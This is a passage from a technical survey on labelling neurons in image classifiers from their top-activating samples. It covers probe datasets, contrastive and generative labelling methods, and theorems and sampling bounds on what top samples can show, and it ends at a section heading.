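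This conclusion is too strong, because a rare concept can't score well even if the neuron responds to it every time. Network Dissection marks the top 0.5% of all locations. If horses cover 0.01% of the locations and the neuron is active on all of them, the overlap score is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. So Neuron 239 could respond to both horses and pool tables and still fail the test. Other pairs of labels might have a shared cause, such as the large circle that both a washer and a bicycle can contain.

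The two collections contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show whole rooms. These differences also affect explanations of the network's predictions. The concepts that best predicted the class "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

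Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each collection to find directions for 32 concepts, by training classifiers on labelled examples. The directions separated images with and without the concept well within their own collection. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction that works well on one collection can therefore be far from the direction found for the same concept with another.

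They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They suggest checking the resemblance by retraining only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on the probe dataset. This recovered 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. It recovered 89.3% for a different model, which was trained and probed on bird photographs from the same collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets instead. Probe data that resembles the training data better shows what the unit does in ordinary use, but checking whether the label still fits when the inputs change requires a second dataset.

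### Concepts missing from the probe data

If a concept never occurs in the probe dataset, it can't appear in the top samples. Viewers can't tell from those samples that it is missing, because some images always rank highest. A unit that responds mainly to horses would still have 15 top images in a collection without horses. Those images might show cows or brown furniture, and might look coherent.

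Images missing from the dataset are a harder problem than labels missing from Network Dissection's list. A longer list, or a language model that can write any label, would supply the missing labels but not the missing images.

Rare concepts cause a similar problem. If a concept appears in a share p of all images, the probability that a random sample of N images contains none is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ. With 50,000 images and a concept that appears in one of every 100,000, this is about 61%. A researcher would need about 1.5 million images to expect 15 examples, enough to fill a typical display. If the sample contained only two or three examples, even a unit that responds only to that concept would have a mixed set of top samples, and a researcher might dismiss it as meaningless.

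## Which of the features shared by the top samples does the unit respond to?

The top samples usually share more than one feature, even when they come from suitable data and look more coherent than a baseline. Pictures of planes often include sky, and pictures of dogs often include grass, so a correct description of the pictures can still be the wrong label for the unit.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* that a neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons, and one that responds to spider webs may get the label "spider". In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), researchers trained a network so that chosen axes of a layer would represent chosen concepts. The top images for the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object against a blue background. The researchers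 concluded that the layer had found a simpler pattern that approximates "airplane".

The search for top samples can itself make the problem worse. Here are the activations of four invented units:

| Image | Responds to dogs | Responds to grass | Needs both | Adds the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog on a sofa | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lawn without a dog | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
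| Bowl of soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog unit's top samples will all contain grass only if nearly every dog in the probe dataset is on grass. But for the units that need both features or add the two, dogs on grass fill the top places even if the dataset has only fifteen such pictures. Ranking by activation favours images that combine features, so they can appear together much more often in the top samples than in the dataset.

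When several labels fit a unit, the choice depends on the person or model naming it. Bouanani and colleagues asked vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to give three labels to each of 200 sparse autoencoder features. Given only the top images, the models produced an average of 390 different labels out of 600, which means many features shared a broad label.

Many labelling methods rely on CLIP, which also has associations of its own. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP often predicts a locomotive or a bullet train when a picture has railway tracks in the background, even if the main object is unrelated. A CLIP-based method could therefore give the label "train" to a unit that responds to tracks.

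### Cropping and masking

One remedy is to hide everything outside the region that activates the unit. Achtibat and colleagues first crop each top image to the receptive field, the part that can influence the unit at the position where it is most active. They then work backwards from the activation to estimate how much each pixel contributed, smooth the resulting heatmap, and black out the pixels below 40% of its maximum.

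Heatmaps can correct a mistaken first impression of what a channel responds to. The top images for one channel included a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drill with a blue spark. The heatmaps instead highlighted the stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks beside the drill. The researchers admit in a footnote that the red dot and the blue spark had distracted them.

In later layers, though, a receptive field can cover the whole image, and cropping to it then removes nothing. Stretching a small activation map over the image, as Network Dissection does, gives only a blurred outline. A mask also can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour, texture and species of a white, shaggy dog. And it can hide relevant context, such as the animals that must be nearby for a grass unit to respond. Blurring the surroundings didn't help people predict which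 part of a new image a unit depended on.

Isolating a region doesn't show which of its features the unit responds to. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) looked for associations between neurons in crop classifiers and the visual characteristics of background patches. The share of associations that passed statistical validation ranged from 19.2% for cassava to 40.5% for sugarcane. The researchers say that even the validated associations don't show which features influence the network's decisions, and they propose changing or removing individual features to find out.

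### Contrast with similar images

If a white dog activates a unit strongly and a similar white dog hardly activates it, "white dog" can't be the whole explanation. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called FALCON.

FALCON crops the strongly activating images and uses CLIP to find the five best captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a very large collection of captioned images. It takes the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions and scores each word by how well its captions match the images, averaged over all the crops. It then looks for contrasting images that meet two conditions:

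- the unit's activation is below its average;
- the layer's other activations are close to their average on the strongly activating images (a dot product of at least 0.7).

These images should share everything with the top images except what the unit represents. FALCON finds captions for them too, and deletes any word that appears in both sets of captions.

For one unit, "white" scored highest (0.37) and "dog" came second (0.30). "Shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor" (a large white dog whose coat hangs in cords) scored lower. The contrasting images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON removed both words. A method without contrast would have ranked them highest.

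Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON's words with crowd workers, who saw both groups of images and picked out the words that fitted only the strongly activating group. They judged 84.23% of the words relevant. In a comparison on 115 features, workers chose FALCON's words as the best description 86.40% of the time, compared with 13.47% for MILAN's. But in both tests, workers judged which words distinguish two sets of pictures, the same criterion FALCON uses to select words. Neither test measured whether new images with those properties would activate the unit.

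Deleting a word from the label can also remove part of the right answer. The contrast with other white dogs suggests that being a white dog isn't enough to activate the unit, but the dog may still matter. If the unit responds only to dogs with corded coats, "dog" belongs in the label. If cords alone are enough, a string mop should activate it too. Pictures of other dogs can't distinguish these cases, so the test requires pictures of cords without a dog.

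FALCON also covers only a small part of a network, because it requires more than ten images above a high activation threshold and only about 20% of units meet this condition. Some of these units have no visible theme. *CoSy* (2024), a study of methods for evaluating labels, could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18.

Kalibhat and colleagues explain groups of units together. One unit's top images mixed fly agaric mushrooms with underwater coral, and another's mixed rockets with morel mushrooms. The images that strongly activated both units showed only morel textures. This gives a clearer label for the pair but doesn't explain either unit alone.

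### Subtracting what the images share

Bouanani and colleagues consider FALCON's deletion of words brittle, because a word can be partly relevant. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, works with CLIP's numerical representations of the images instead. It pairs each top image with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the unit below its average. If p and n are the representations of the two images, each with length 1, it computes

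v = p − γ (p·n) n

The term (p·n) n is the part of p in the direction of n, and γ sets how much of it to remove, from none (0) to all (1). The method combines the results over all pairs, giving more weight to higher activations, and picks the label whose text representation fits best.

To see why this can work, suppose that the top image combines a carton and a cat, so that p = αc + βf, where c is the direction for cartons and f the direction for cats. If the paired image shows only a cat, then n = f, and the formula gives

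v = αc + [(1 − γ)β − γα(c·f)] f

With γ = 1, the subtraction removes the cat's contribution β, but if the two directions overlap, it also removes the part of the carton's representation that resembles the cat's.

Almost all the top images for one sparse autoencoder feature showed spiders. Contrastive Semantic Projection labeled the feature "spider web", while other methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". Images of webs activated the feature strongly, but images generated from the spider labels didn't. The fifth of the original top images showed a web with no spider, which was easy to miss among so many spiders.

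The average gain is smaller than this example suggests. Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and measured the unit's average activation on them as a share of its maximum on real images. Across four sets of units and three lists of candidate labels, this share averaged about 43% for their method, 41% for CLIP-Dissect and 38% for SemanticLens, the method they had extended. Linear explanations, which use the whole activation range, still predicted activations on real images better (a correlation of about 0.28, compared with 0.25).

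Adding contrasting images also helped at an earlier stage, when vision-language models propose candidate labels. It raised the average number of different labels from 390 to 529 out of 600.

Too strong a contrast can remove the correct label. For a feature that other methods correctly labelled "elephant", the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed much of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the method returned "elephant tree", a plant. With a weaker contrast (γ = 0.5), it returned "African elephant".

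The same problem affected a model for detecting skin cancer, where top and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect on this model, but γ = 0.5 scored higher than any other method once the candidate labels came from contrasting images. The best γ therefore depends on how similar the images are, and a researcher who doesn't already know what the unit represents has no obvious way to choose it.

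### Controlled negatives

Ideally, each contrasting image would differ from a top image in only one feature. Real collections rarely contain such pairs, so Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues tried generating them in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (ICLR workshop, 2026).

They start with an image's representation z in a vision model and a direction v for the feature. To change the feature's activation from a(z) to a chosen value a*, they compute

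z* = z + (a* − a(z)) v ÷ |v|²

An image generator turns two representations into pictures, one made for a high value and one for a low value. The two pictures should differ only in the feature, for example the same face with and without glasses.

The study compared this with simpler ways of choosing negatives, which are contrasting images that should not activate the feature. It covered sparse autoencoder features for synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images. GPT-4.1 proposed a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which of up to 200 other images activated the feature. Half of those images did. The table gives the average F1 score, and guessing would score 50%.

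| Negatives shown to the model | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Most similar real images | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs worked best for faces but did worse than using no negatives on the other two collections. Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept. An image generator can remove a pair of glasses without changing the rest of the face, but it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Random negatives were the safest choice, though their advantage over using none on tissue samples is too small to be reliable.

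The poor results for similar real images seem to contradict the gains that Bouanani and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies choose these images differently. Bouanani and colleagues accept only images on which the unit's activation is below its average. Meissen and colleagues lower the feature's activation in the representation and then take the nearest real image, which may still activate the feature strongly. If it does, the vision-language model receives an example of the concept as a negative.

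The F1 scores aren't enough to settle which label is right, because a wrong label can also score well if its feature usually appears with the correct one. Meissen and colleagues estimate the wrong label's score from φ, the score the unit would get with its correct label, and c, the share of images with the correct feature that also fit the wrong label. They assume that the same share of images fitting the wrong label have the correct feature. If the errors are also independent, the wrong label scores about c × φ. For a carton unit with φ = 0.95, the label "cat" would score 0.86 if 90% of images with cartons also showed cats, and vice versa. A unit that responded to cats, but less reliably, could get the same score.

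A small test with known answers shows this. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise 14 attributes of faces, then had GPT-4.1 label the resulting directions using random negatives. It correctly labelled "eyeglasses" as "wearing glasses", but it labelled "dark hair" as "visible natural hair (no head coverings)" and "headphones" as "wearing a headset with microphone". Despite such errors, the labels averaged 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names.

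### Choosing samples by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues change which images people see in the first place, ranking them by the unit's estimated relevance to an output rather than by its activation. The estimate starts with the score for a class, such as "dog", and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then a unit i in the layer below receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) Rⱼ

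where zᵢⱼ is the unit's activation times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the sum of all such inputs to j. A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above.

The two rankings can differ because a unit's effect depends on other units. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, A − B) from units A and B, and that its relevance equals its output:

| Invented image | A | B | Neuron's output | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
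|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Image 1 activates A more strongly, but B cancels the effect, so A contributes nothing to the neuron's output. Ranking by activation would put image 1 first, but ranking by relevance would put image 2 first. In a layer of a real ResNet, the correlation between activation and relevance was 0.547 for one strongly activating neuron, but only 0.111 between the averages of different neurons in the same channel.

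The VGG-16 network recognised a photograph of a safe partly from a watermark, a line of pale text across the picture. The researchers found the channels that contributed most in that region. Judging by the images with the highest activations, these channels seemed to represent white strokes, but in the images with the highest relevance, the strokes formed written characters.

One of the channels, 361, also contributed to classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", where many of the training photographs had similar watermarks. But for "puma" and "spider web", it helped the network recognise whiskers and the strands of the web. "White strokes" is therefore a reasonable label for what activates the channel, even though the network uses it to detect written characters in certain classes.

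Ranking images by a unit's relevance to "dog", meaning how much it contributes to that output, doesn't separate features that occur together. Most of the top images will probably show dogs along with whatever usually surrounds them, so the unit could be contributing evidence from the fur, the grass or a collar. The relevance scores are also estimates that depend on the rule used to pass relevance back through the network. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the most activating and the most relevant images, since each set shows something different about the unit.

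They also tested their explanations on people, who had to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced a network's prediction. With the relevance-based images and heatmaps, participants recognised an influence in 89.1% of cases and its absence in 72.6%. For Grad-CAM, a widely used type of heatmap and the next best method, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. But the other groups saw only heatmaps, without example images, so the study doesn't show whether choosing images by relevance is better than choosing them by activation.

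### Generating images from the label

A researcher can also turn the proposed label into new pictures and measure whether they activate the unit. Ji and colleagues do this in a method called SIEVE, published in March 2026. It has three stages:

1. **Select.** SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by the median and keeps the unit only if the ratio is above 10. This removes units that respond about equally to most images.
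2. **Hypothesise.** It takes the unit's top 20 images, crops them to the most active region and sorts the crops into clusters, so that a polysemantic unit can have several labels. CLIP then chooses the two best-matching labels for each cluster from a fixed list.
3. **Verify.** An image generator makes pictures from each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the images in the probe dataset do.

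Neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both based on strongly activating images. Pictures generated from "curly dense coat" exceeded the activation threshold 98% of the time, but those generated from "small round beards" did so only 26% of the time. By definition, 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, so even 26% is well above the ordinary rate. The generated beards may have some feature the neuron responds to, such as curly hair, but the beard label misses most of what it responds to.

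Ji and colleagues also compared SIEVE with older methods on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 46.10% |
| FALCON | 46.32% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.91% |
| SIEVE, without the verification stage | 72.87% |
| SIEVE | 86.29% |

FALCON's labels did no better than MILAN's here, although crowd workers had preferred them by more than six to one. The comparison is indirect because Kalibhat and colleagues mainly studied networks trained without labelled data. Still, it suggests that a label can convincingly describe the difference between two sets of pictures without being a better guide to what activates the unit.

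SIEVE's own figure is inflated because the method discards every label with a below-average activation rate and then averages the rest. If four labels had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.85 without any label getting better. The 72.87% SIEVE gets without this stage is therefore a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's 57.91%. Discarding bad labels is useful in practice, but it leaves some units with fewer labels or none. The exact ratio for selecting units matters little, since thresholds from 4 to 12 gave averages between 85.6% and 86.3%.

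The activation rate estimates only the hit rate, and only on generated images. It doesn't measure how often the unit responds to images that the label doesn't cover, so a label that is too narrow can score well. If a unit responds to every kind of dog, pictures of komondors will activate it nearly every time, and "komondor" will score about as high as "dog".

Features that occur together in the top samples can also occur together in the generated pictures. A generator prompted for a spider may add a web, which would make the label "spider" seem to fit a unit that responds to the web. The pictures may also differ from the network's training data. SIEVE's average was 75.45% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, compared with 84.40% for one trained on ordinary photographs of places.

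Ji and colleagues also used ablation to examine a ResNet-50 neuron that seemed to respond to cats' eyes. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy mainly on classes of cats. This supports a link with cats, but the result would probably be much the same if the neuron responded to whiskers or to the whole face. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require pictures of cats with their eyes hidden and pictures of other animals with similar eyes.

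## Can top samples ever guarantee a correct account of a unit?

Contrasting images, relevance scores and generated pictures can all lead to better labels, but each fails for some units. To guarantee a correct account of a unit, the top samples would have to rule out every wrong account without any assumptions about how units usually behave, and simple arithmetic shows that they rule out few.

### What the top k inputs leave open

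Suppose a display shows the k inputs in the probe dataset with the highest activations, and the lowest of these activations is a. Every other input in the dataset then has an activation of at most a. If activations can't be negative, as after a ReLU, each of these other activations could be anything from 0 to a, regardless of the rest.

A guess of g for one of these inputs is off by g if the true value is 0 and by a − g if it is a. The larger of these two errors is smallest when g = a/2, so the best blind guess has a worst-case error of a/2.

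Top samples can reveal all of a unit's activations in a dataset if the unit is active on few enough inputs. If a sparse autoencoder feature is active on only 12 inputs, a display of the top 15 includes all of them, and the viewer knows that the feature's activation is zero on every other input in the dataset. For a unit that is active on thousands of inputs, the weakest activation displayed is usually well above zero, and the viewer knows only that the activations not shown are no higher than that. This upper limit doesn't apply to inputs outside the dataset, which can activate the unit more strongly than any of the samples.

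In a probe dataset of 50,000 images, the same 20 photographs of dogs could activate two hypothetical units most strongly. The units could still respond differently to the other 49,980 images.

| Images | Number | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20, all dogs | 20 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Other dogs | 4,980 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats | 2,000 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Everything else | 43,000 | 0 | 0 |

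Here a is 8, so the best blind guess for a cat is 4, which is off by 4 for unit A and by 3.9 for unit B. The label "dog" fits all the images that activate unit A but only 1% of those that activate unit B. Unit B is an excellent cat detector, with a hit rate of 100% and a label fit of 99%, but none of its top 20 images shows a cat.

The design of neural networks does not rule out such a pair. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can output any chosen values for n different inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes about 250,000 weights, less than a sixth as many as in a small image classifier they trained.

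Their construction first turns each image x into a single number, v·x, with v chosen so that no two images get the same number. The output is

c(x) = w₁ max(v·x − t₁, 0) + w₂ max(v·x − t₂, 0) + …

with one term per image. The first threshold, t₁, lies just below the lowest image, and each later one lies between two neighbouring images. The lowest image therefore activates only the first term, and w₁ sets its value. The next image activates the first two terms, and w₂ corrects its value without changing the one before. Continuing in this way gives every image the value it should have, so one choice of weights produces unit A and another produces unit B.

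### The highest and lowest points of a function

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a related result about the synthetic images from activation maximisation. They treat the unit as a function f and assume that the method works perfectly. It gives the observer

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max),

which are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations of all possible inputs, and the two activations themselves. A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every input. It could be a formula, a program or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest gap between prediction and activation on any input.

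A decoder can predict the value halfway between f_min and f_max for every input without using any pictures. By Proposition 1, its error is never more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2.

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the function's range. For any decoder and any function f, there is another function f′ that has the same highest and lowest points as f, but on which the decoder is wrong by at least that much. This remains true even if the observer knows that f is a neural network, or that it is monotonic, meaning it never switches between rising and falling.

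The proof is short. Suppose that the input is one number between 0 and 1, and that the activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Another rises in a straight line to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. Both have the same Φ, so the decoder must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 the true values are 0 and 1, and any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches create ties for the highest and lowest points, but tilting them very slightly removes the ties and barely changes the errors.)

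Both functions are monotonic and piecewise linear, and a large enough ReLU network can represent any such function exactly. Geirhos and colleagues also extend the theorem to perfectly trained networks by describing data for which one or the other function is the ideal result.

Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the decoder only has to decide whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It still fails on the same pair of functions, because at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

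Both theorems measure error on the worst input, which is a harsh standard. Geirhos and colleagues say that average errors would give the same result up to a constant, but their reason is faulty, because two functions can differ greatly at one point and hardly at all elsewhere. The conclusion still holds for neural networks, but showing this takes a different pair of functions. One is at its minimum except for a narrow peak, and the other is at its maximum except for a narrow dip. They differ by almost the whole range on almost every input, so any decoder has an average error of nearly half the range for at least one of them.

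### What the observer would need to know

The theorems leave open whether an observer who knows more about the function could do better. Geirhos and colleagues went through ten levels of prior knowledge, from none at all to knowing that the function is constant:

| What the observer knows about f | Can a decoder reliably predict f(x), even approximately? | Can it tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
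|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training data ideally | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
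| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Top samples can't guarantee a correct account of a unit, because for nearly every function in the class, another function in the class has the same extremes and the decoder predicts it incorrectly. Some predictions may still be correct.

Two points determine a straight line, so the lowest and highest samples are enough to identify a linear function of one input, but not of two. Let x be the amount of dog in a picture and y the amount of grass, both from 0 to 1. The functions 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y both have their minimum of 0 when the picture has neither and their maximum of 1 when it has both in full. For a dog without grass, however, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. An observer who sees only the exact extremes therefore can't tell whether the function responds mainly to dogs or to grass, even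 knowing that it is a weighted sum.

These two functions show that a minimum at (0, 0) doesn't always let the observer recover a weighted sum exactly, although the appendix by Geirhos and colleagues lists it as an exception in which the observer can. A real exception occurs when the search limits the overall size of the input rather than the value of each pixel. The highest point then lies in the direction of the weights, so the observer can recover them.

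For convex functions, the appendix proves only that the error can be at least a quarter of the range. This leaves open the possibility that convexity reduces the worst-case error, but it does not. For example, f(x) = x and a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises steeply to 1 are both convex and have the same extremes. At x = 0.99 their values are 0.99 and 0, so an account based only on the extremes must be wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them.

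### A limit on how fast the activation changes

The most promising row in the table is a known limit L on how much the activation can change per unit of distance, because each top sample then gives a lower bound on the activation of nearby inputs. If a sample has an activation of 10, any input at distance r from it has an activation of at least 10 − Lr. Beyond a distance of 10/L, this bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any activation.

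"Small L" is a narrow condition. The activation has to get from its minimum to its maximum, so L can't be below the range divided by the distance between the points where they occur. The proof of Theorem 1 works whenever L is at least twice that. In the example with one number, L would help only if it were between 1 and 2. Even with L = 1.5, an input at x = 0.5 could have an activation anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and for the middle third of the inputs the observer couldn't tell whether the activation is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

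*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four image datasets, images from different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is much larger than the small pixel changes used to fool classifiers. A function that changes no faster than 1/r around each image can therefore separate the classes perfectly. So a unit could obey this limit and still go from fully active to silent between an image of a dog and the most similar image of a cat.

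It is also hard to find a usable L for a real network. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes tight upper bounds as "far from straightforward to compute" and instead multiplies the upper bounds of the separate layers. Ten layers with a bound of 3 each would give 59,049, which is far too high to constrain the activation on anything but near-copies of a top sample. Measuring how fast the activation changes on real inputs gives only a lower bound on L, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

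### From extreme points to top dataset samples

Φ gives one input, chosen from all possible inputs, while a display of top samples shows the several inputs in a dataset that activate the unit most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues say in their appendix that the theorems extend to this case, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten points and still behave very differently close by. They call this "easy to see" but don't give a proof. They also note that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its top samples mislead.

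For any dataset and any top k, the construction by Zhang and colleagues can be used to build two neural networks that both reproduce the top k but differ on all the other inputs. One gives those inputs 0, and the other gives them values just below a, the lowest activation in the top k. Any decoder receives the same samples in both cases, so on each of the other inputs it is wrong by almost a/2 or more for one of the two networks. Showing the lowest samples as well narrows the range of possible values only if their activations are well above zero.

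The extension would need separate proofs for the more restricted classes, such as monotonic functions, because twenty known points can rule out more functions than two points can.

### Worst cases and trained networks

A researcher could reply that the units people study come from trained networks, which might rarely contain units like B. People also predict the responses of real units well in some tests, such as the two-image task of Borowski and colleagues.

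Geirhos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, see no contradiction, because choosing between two extreme images is easier than predicting the response to an arbitrary input, and because a person's expectations can happen to suit a particular unit. They add that for every unit on which an observer succeeds, there is a possible unit with the same extremes on which the observer fails, and that nobody can currently tell in advance which kind a given unit is.

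The practical importance of the theorems depends on how often training produces units whose top samples mislead. If it almost never does, people who interpret units from their top samples can be right nearly all the time, even though the theorems still hold. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this frequency is an open question, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could plausibly learn.

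Units A and B are less plausible, because both respond to 20 dogs and ignore 4,980 others. But the same problem arises with a more natural pair, in which one unit responds to all dogs and the other responds to all dogs and, slightly less strongly, to all cats. Something similar occurs in practice, as with the ResNet-50 neuron whose top images show snow and skiing but whose lower activations include many dogs.

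There is good evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. When they chose the weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

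They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the first half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the second half. The networks did much better than this when the true function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), attributes the success of deep networks to this preference for simple functions and to structure in the data.

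So an assumption of simplicity can make prediction possible where mathematics alone rules it out. But it doesn't make top samples sufficient. The networks in this experiment learned from inputs that were not limited to those with the highest values, and the simplicity was in the whole network's output rather than in a hidden unit's activation. Also, "dogs" and "dogs and cats" are both simple, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

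The structure also depends on the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet after replacing every label with a random one, and it still learned the assigned labels of 95.20% of the training images. On new images its accuracy was 0.11%, about the level of chance. Training can therefore produce very irregular functions when fitting the data requires them.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a direct link between simplicity and interpretability in 84 units of an image classifier. They changed strongly activating photographs step by step to raise each unit's activation, and measured how sharply the direction of change turned between steps. People predicted a unit's behavior better when the first steps turned less (a correlation of −0.36). But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). The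 researchers call this work preliminary, and it is far from providing a test that could guarantee a unit can be judged safely by its top samples.

### What 738 random inputs can guarantee

Randomly chosen inputs do come with a guarantee, and it requires no assumptions about the unit. Suppose that a researcher wants to know a rate, such as the share of images that activate a unit, and draws n images at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share in the sample differs from the true share by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this probability below δ, the researcher needs

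n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 737.8, so 738 random images are enough to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the collection has 50,000 images or 50 billion. The researcher has to fix the number beforehand because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, the formula doesn't justify checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good.

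Unlike the guarantee in the theorems, this one concerns a rate over many inputs, so the activation for any particular input can still be unexpected. But top samples can't guarantee a rate either. Units A and B have the same top 20 samples, yet the label fit of "dog" is 100% for one and 1% for the other. A random sample of 100 images would probably reveal the difference. Since 4% of the dataset shows cats, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one, and unit B would be active on it.

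If the probe dataset is a random sample of n inputs, its top samples show roughly how rare activations as strong as theirs are. A new input has a chance of about k/(n + 1) of exceeding the k-th highest activation, which is 0.04% for the 20th highest of 50,000. But the top samples don't show what inputs with weaker activations contain.

The number 738 counts only the inputs relevant to the rate being estimated. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) shows that these are the inputs with the label for the hit rate, and the active inputs for label fit. The invented unit from earlier is active on 2% of images, in a dataset where 10% show dogs. A random sample would need about 7,400 images to include 738 of dogs, and about 36,900 to include 738 that activate the unit. It takes less work to run the network on the whole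 dataset and draw 738 images at random from all the active ones, which is quite different from taking the 738 with the highest activations.

Comparing many labels also raises the number of relevant inputs needed, because one label may score well by luck. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing δ by the number of labels. For a list of 20,000 words, estimating each rate then takes 2,719 relevant inputs instead of 738.

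A margin of five percentage points is also too coarse for measuring a low false-alarm rate. Narrowing it to half a point takes 100 times as many inputs, or about 73,800. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary here, and an exact calculation can give a narrower one. If none of 738 random images without the label activated the unit, the exact 95% interval would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.5%.

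A random sample may not contain any examples of a rare concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore make some images more likely to be sampled, especially those that activate the unit strongly and seem to show the concept. To correct for this, an image that is ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. Estimating the correlation between a label and a unit's activations this way took about 30 times fewer labelled images than sampling every image with equal probability.

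A sample can favour strong activations and still support an unbiased estimate if every image has a known, nonzero chance of being included. A display of the top k samples gives images ranked below the k-th no chance of being included, and no weighting can correct for this.

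## How should a label drawn from top samples be tested?

Random sampling can estimate a rate to within a known margin, but a researcher must first choose a rate or score that would expose a bad label. In the most common test, people look at a unit's top samples and judge whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only label fit, the share of strongly activating inputs that carry the label.

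A label's score is also too high when the label is tested on the samples that suggested it, because whoever wrote it chose words to fit them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a label on inputs that were not used to produce it. New top samples remove this bias, but a label that is too broad can still get a perfect score on them.

Another approach is to compare a label with descriptions people wrote for the same unit, as Hernandez and colleagues did for MILAN. But those people also saw only the top images. The comparison also assumes that each unit has one correct description, which is doubtful for polysemantic units.

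### Scoring the "pet" unit

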